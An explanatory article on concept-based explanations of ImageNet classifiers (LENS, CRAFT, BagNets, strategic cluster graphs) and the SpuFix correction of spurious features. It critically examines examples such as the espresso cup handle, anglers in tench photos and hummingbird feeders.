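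On its LENS home page, the Serre Lab calls the cup's handle a bias for the espresso class. In the Holistic paper, Fel and colleagues report that the handle is the largest contributor in one group of espresso images. In the largest group, the main contributor is the coffee in the cup, and in others it is foam, latte art or transparent cups.

So the handle raises the espresso logit, in some pictures more than any other sub-concept does. It is less clear whether the handle causes errors. ImageNet also has the classes "cup" and "coffee mug", and handles probably raise those logits too. If the classifier labels an empty cup with a handle "coffee mug", the handle is spurious evidence for espresso but not harmful by Neuhaus and colleagues' definition.

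### Anglers in photographs of tench

Researchers noticed the people in tench photographs several years before LENS. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks called BagNets. A BagNet computes a logit for each class from each small patch of an image separately, then averages them across patches, so each patch's contribution is known exactly rather than estimated afterwards.

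Brendel and Bethge searched ImageNet's validation images for the patches with the highest logits for each class. For tench, these patches often showed fingers in front of a greenish background. Fingers are a good predictor of the label because people in tench photographs typically hold the fish up like a trophy.

This is strong evidence about BagNets, but they may rely on fingers more than other networks do. Their largest patches are 33 by 33 pixels in images of 224 by 224, so a patch rarely contains a whole fish. Even so, the correct class was among a BagNet's top five predictions for 87.6% of images. Its logits correlated at 0.88 with those of VGG-16, an ordinary network, and hiding the patches that mattered most to BagNets also lowered the confidence of ordinary networks. These comparisons cover many classes and don't test fingers in particular.

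The BagNets responded to fingers and Serre mentioned a face, so comparing the angler with the fish on a tench page requires first adding up the contributions of all the angler's parts. The supplement to the CRAFT paper has synthetic images for some tench sub-concepts but gives no weights.

The later test in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* showed that a network can recognise tench without a person holding them, but it couldn't show whether an angler in the image makes the network mistake other fish for tench.

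*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) examines this kind of error for a group of fish classes. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The models studied include SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which learn from images without labels. The researchers used an object detector to select fish photographs that contained people. They then gave the larger classes equal weight, so that guessing the fish most often photographed with people would no longer improve a model's accuracy.

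On these rebalanced photographs, accuracy fell below 80% for SimCLR and was only 75.6% for BarlowTwins. Both models tended to assign any fish with a person to one of six classes, often wrongly. The researchers attributed this to the models' weak representation of the fish themselves, so a ResNet50 trained with labels may do better. But the result shows how a network could recognise every tench and still have a harmful bias that causes errors on other fish held by anglers.

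### Strategic cluster graphs

A class weight can't show which images depend on which sub-concept. To show this, Fel and colleagues introduce the strategic cluster graph in the Holistic paper, the coloured map of images that LENS uses. They calculate each sub-concept's contribution to each image's classification with NMF and integrated gradients at the penultimate layer. They then reduce each image's list of contributions to two coordinates with UMAP, which tries to keep similar items close together, and colour the image by the sub-concept that contributes most.

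Two neighbouring images in the graph therefore get their logits from similar sub-concepts, even if their activations differ in other ways. The colour contains much less information than the position. Here are photographs A and B from the invented tench class, with a third one added:

| Photograph | Torso | Head | Angler's face | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 0 | Torso |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | Torso |
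| C | 2 | 2.1 | 2 | Head |

B has the same colour as A, but its contributions are much closer to C's. So a sharp colour boundary can run through a group of nearly identical images. Large distances on the map are also unreliable, because UMAP mainly preserves the closest neighbours.

A separate cluster doesn't have to be a bias either. The graph for zucchini has clusters for sliced zucchini, stacked zucchini, the spotted skin, the flower and zucchini in a vegetable garden. Most of these are different views of the vegetable, and only the garden cluster is mainly background.

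#### Lemons, oranges and a cathedral

The graph for "lemon" has four sub-concepts: peel texture, which dominates 90% of the images, the shape of a lemon wedge, green objects hanging on a tree, and a pile of round, yellow objects. The pile has a reliability of only 40%, so it is the obvious place to start looking for errors.

A researcher would then look at the pictures in that cluster. Some may show heaps of other yellow fruit that the classifier mistook for lemons. Others may show a market stall with lemons next to oranges, labeled "orange". ImageNet gives each picture only one label, so a prediction of "lemon" would count as an error there even though the picture contains lemons.

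Fel and colleagues also use the graph to explain individual mistakes. They say the network labelled an orange "lemon" because the two fruits share a peel texture, and a cathedral roof "lemon" because of its wedge shape.

In both cases, the sub-concept that contributed most to the lemon logit may not have favoured lemon over the other classes. Oranges have the same kind of peel, so the texture may raise the orange logit even more. If so, something else, such as the colour, caused the mistake.

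The wedge shape is a more useful finding because few people would have guessed it from the photograph. A researcher could test whether the shape mattered by changing the roof's outline while keeping its colour and texture. If the label stays "lemon", the shape was not necessary for the mistake.

### Do these explanations help people predict a network?

An accurate explanation can still be of little use to the people who read it. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT helps people predict a network's answers, using a method that Julien Colin, Fel and colleagues had developed for heatmaps in 2021.

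Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, completed three rounds, and each person saw only one type of explanation throughout. In each round, they studied five images with the network's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. They could look back at the earlier examples while predicting.

The utility score is the average accuracy of a group divided by that of people who saw the images and answers but no explanations. A score of 1 therefore means that the explanation made no difference. The study had three tasks:

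- **Husky or wolf:** finding a bias in the network.
- **Leaves:** working out how a network classifies leaves from a fossil-plant dataset, which is hard for untrained people.
- **Kit fox or red fox:** understanding a network's more complicated mistakes.

The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds, with the utility score in brackets:

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
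|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% (1.00) | 75.2% (1.00) | 59.9% (1.00) |
| ACE | 71.0% (1.15) | 78.6% (1.05) | 47.0% (0.78) |
| Best heatmap for the task | 82.5% (1.34) | 85.0% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% (1.38) | 84.6% (1.12) | 52.8% (0.88) |
| CRAFT with concept attribution maps | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |

CRAFT clearly helped with huskies and wolves, where Grad-CAM was the best heatmap method. The concepts alone did only slightly better than Grad-CAM, and adding the maps raised accuracy by another ten percentage points. People apparently benefited from seeing both what the network responded to and where it was.

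On the leaves task, CRAFT beat the best heatmap by about one percentage point. Thirty-two people saw the full CRAFT explanations, and each answered 21 test questions. Random variation gives their average a standard error of about 1.3 points, even without counting differences between people. The task is therefore weak evidence that CRAFT is better than heatmaps, though both did better than no explanation.

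For foxes, CRAFT made people worse at predicting the network's decisions. They were right 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. No heatmap helped noticeably either. One possible reason is that the two kinds of fox share most of their parts, so their separate lists of sub-concepts may look much the same, as they did for malamutes and huskies. Contrastive weights might help more, but the study didn't include them.

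For the first task, the supplement gives a total of 84 participants, but the groups it lists have 32, 22 and 22, which add up to 76. This could be a typing error, for example if one group had 30 people rather than 22. The numbers for the other two tasks add up. For all three tasks, the supplement lists only the groups that saw CRAFT or ACE, so the heatmap and baseline scores presumably come from the 2021 study, with other participants.

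The study also tested only complete explanations. No group saw the same sub-concepts with different weights, so the scores can't show whether the weights helped. Researchers could test this by showing one group the correct weights, a second group shuffled weights and a third group none. If all three groups predicted the network's decisions equally well, any benefit from the explanations would come from the images and maps.

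### From a diagnosis to a measured correction

If a sub-concept causes errors, removing its contribution should reduce them. Neuhaus and colleagues tested this with SpuFix, a method that corrects a network without retraining it.

They started with a ResNet50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. For each ImageNet class, they multiplied the numbers in the penultimate layer by the class weights, so that the results added up to the logit apart from a constant. They then ran PCA on the results for the class's training images. The logit becomes

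logit = α₁ + α₂ + … + a constant

where each α is the contribution of one direction, relative to the average training image of the class.

A person examined ten directions per class, which took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. For each direction, they saw a synthetic image, the five training images with the highest contributions, and heatmaps. They marked the direction as spurious if all of these pointed to something other than the object. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious directions remained across 233 classes.

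SpuFix subtracts the contributions of these directions from the logit whenever they are positive. Hummingbirds are a good illustration, because networks often label bird feeders "hummingbird", even when the feeder has a bee on it and no hummingbird. With invented logits, the correction looks like this:

| Photograph | Hummingbird logit | Feeder's contribution | Corrected logit | Highest other logit | New label |
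|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird at a feeder | 15 | 4 | 11 | 6 | Hummingbird |
| Bee on a feeder | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 (bee) | Bee |

The bird supplies enough evidence to keep its label without the feeder, and the bee gets the right label.

To measure the effect on real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues used their collection of images that show the spurious feature without the object, 75 for each of 100 classes. For each class, they calculated the AUC, which measures how well the network's probabilities separate these images from real examples of the class. An AUC of 1 means that every real example gets a higher probability than every image without the object, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

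| Network | AUC before | AUC after | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 used to find the directions | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The correction worked well for the original network, though it lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Neuhaus and colleagues argue that some of the correct answers lost had been right for the wrong reason. In the class "puck", for example, the puck is often outside the cropped test image, so the network must have relied on the surroundings.

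The improvement may be large partly because of how the researchers chose the test images. They ranked candidates by the contribution of the same spurious direction that SpuFix later subtracts, and kept only images that at least two of four networks had misclassified. Photographs chosen without using that direction would be a harder test.

For the other networks, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for the direction that varied most closely with the original one across the training images, but the gains were much smaller. For ConvNeXt-L, training first on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset made far more difference than SpuFix did. That dataset has separate classes for things like bird feeders and flags, so training on it rewards a network for telling them apart from hummingbirds and flagpoles.

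#### Why a ranking by average weight can miss a harmful feature

Neuhaus and colleagues chose their ten directions from the 128 with the most variation. They generated a synthetic image for each of the 128 and kept the ten whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. Choosing directions this way, rather than by average contribution, favours features that can trigger the label by themselves.

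An earlier search for spurious features instead examined, for each class, the five individual numbers in the penultimate layer with the highest average contribution. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied both approaches to the same network, the earlier search missed the bird feeder. The feeder is clearly visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training images so, like the fishing net in the earlier example, it can have a low average contribution even if it adds a lot where it appears. The earlier search probably also missed it because it looked at single numbers rather than directions.

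Anyone using a ranking to look for biases should therefore also sort the sub-concepts by their largest contributions in individual images.

The test data for a correction also need to be chosen carefully. Neuhaus and colleagues mention a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from and worked poorly at other hospitals. Removing such a feature could lower the detector's accuracy at the original hospital, where the feature helps predict pneumonia. The benefit would appear only in images from hospitals outside the training data.
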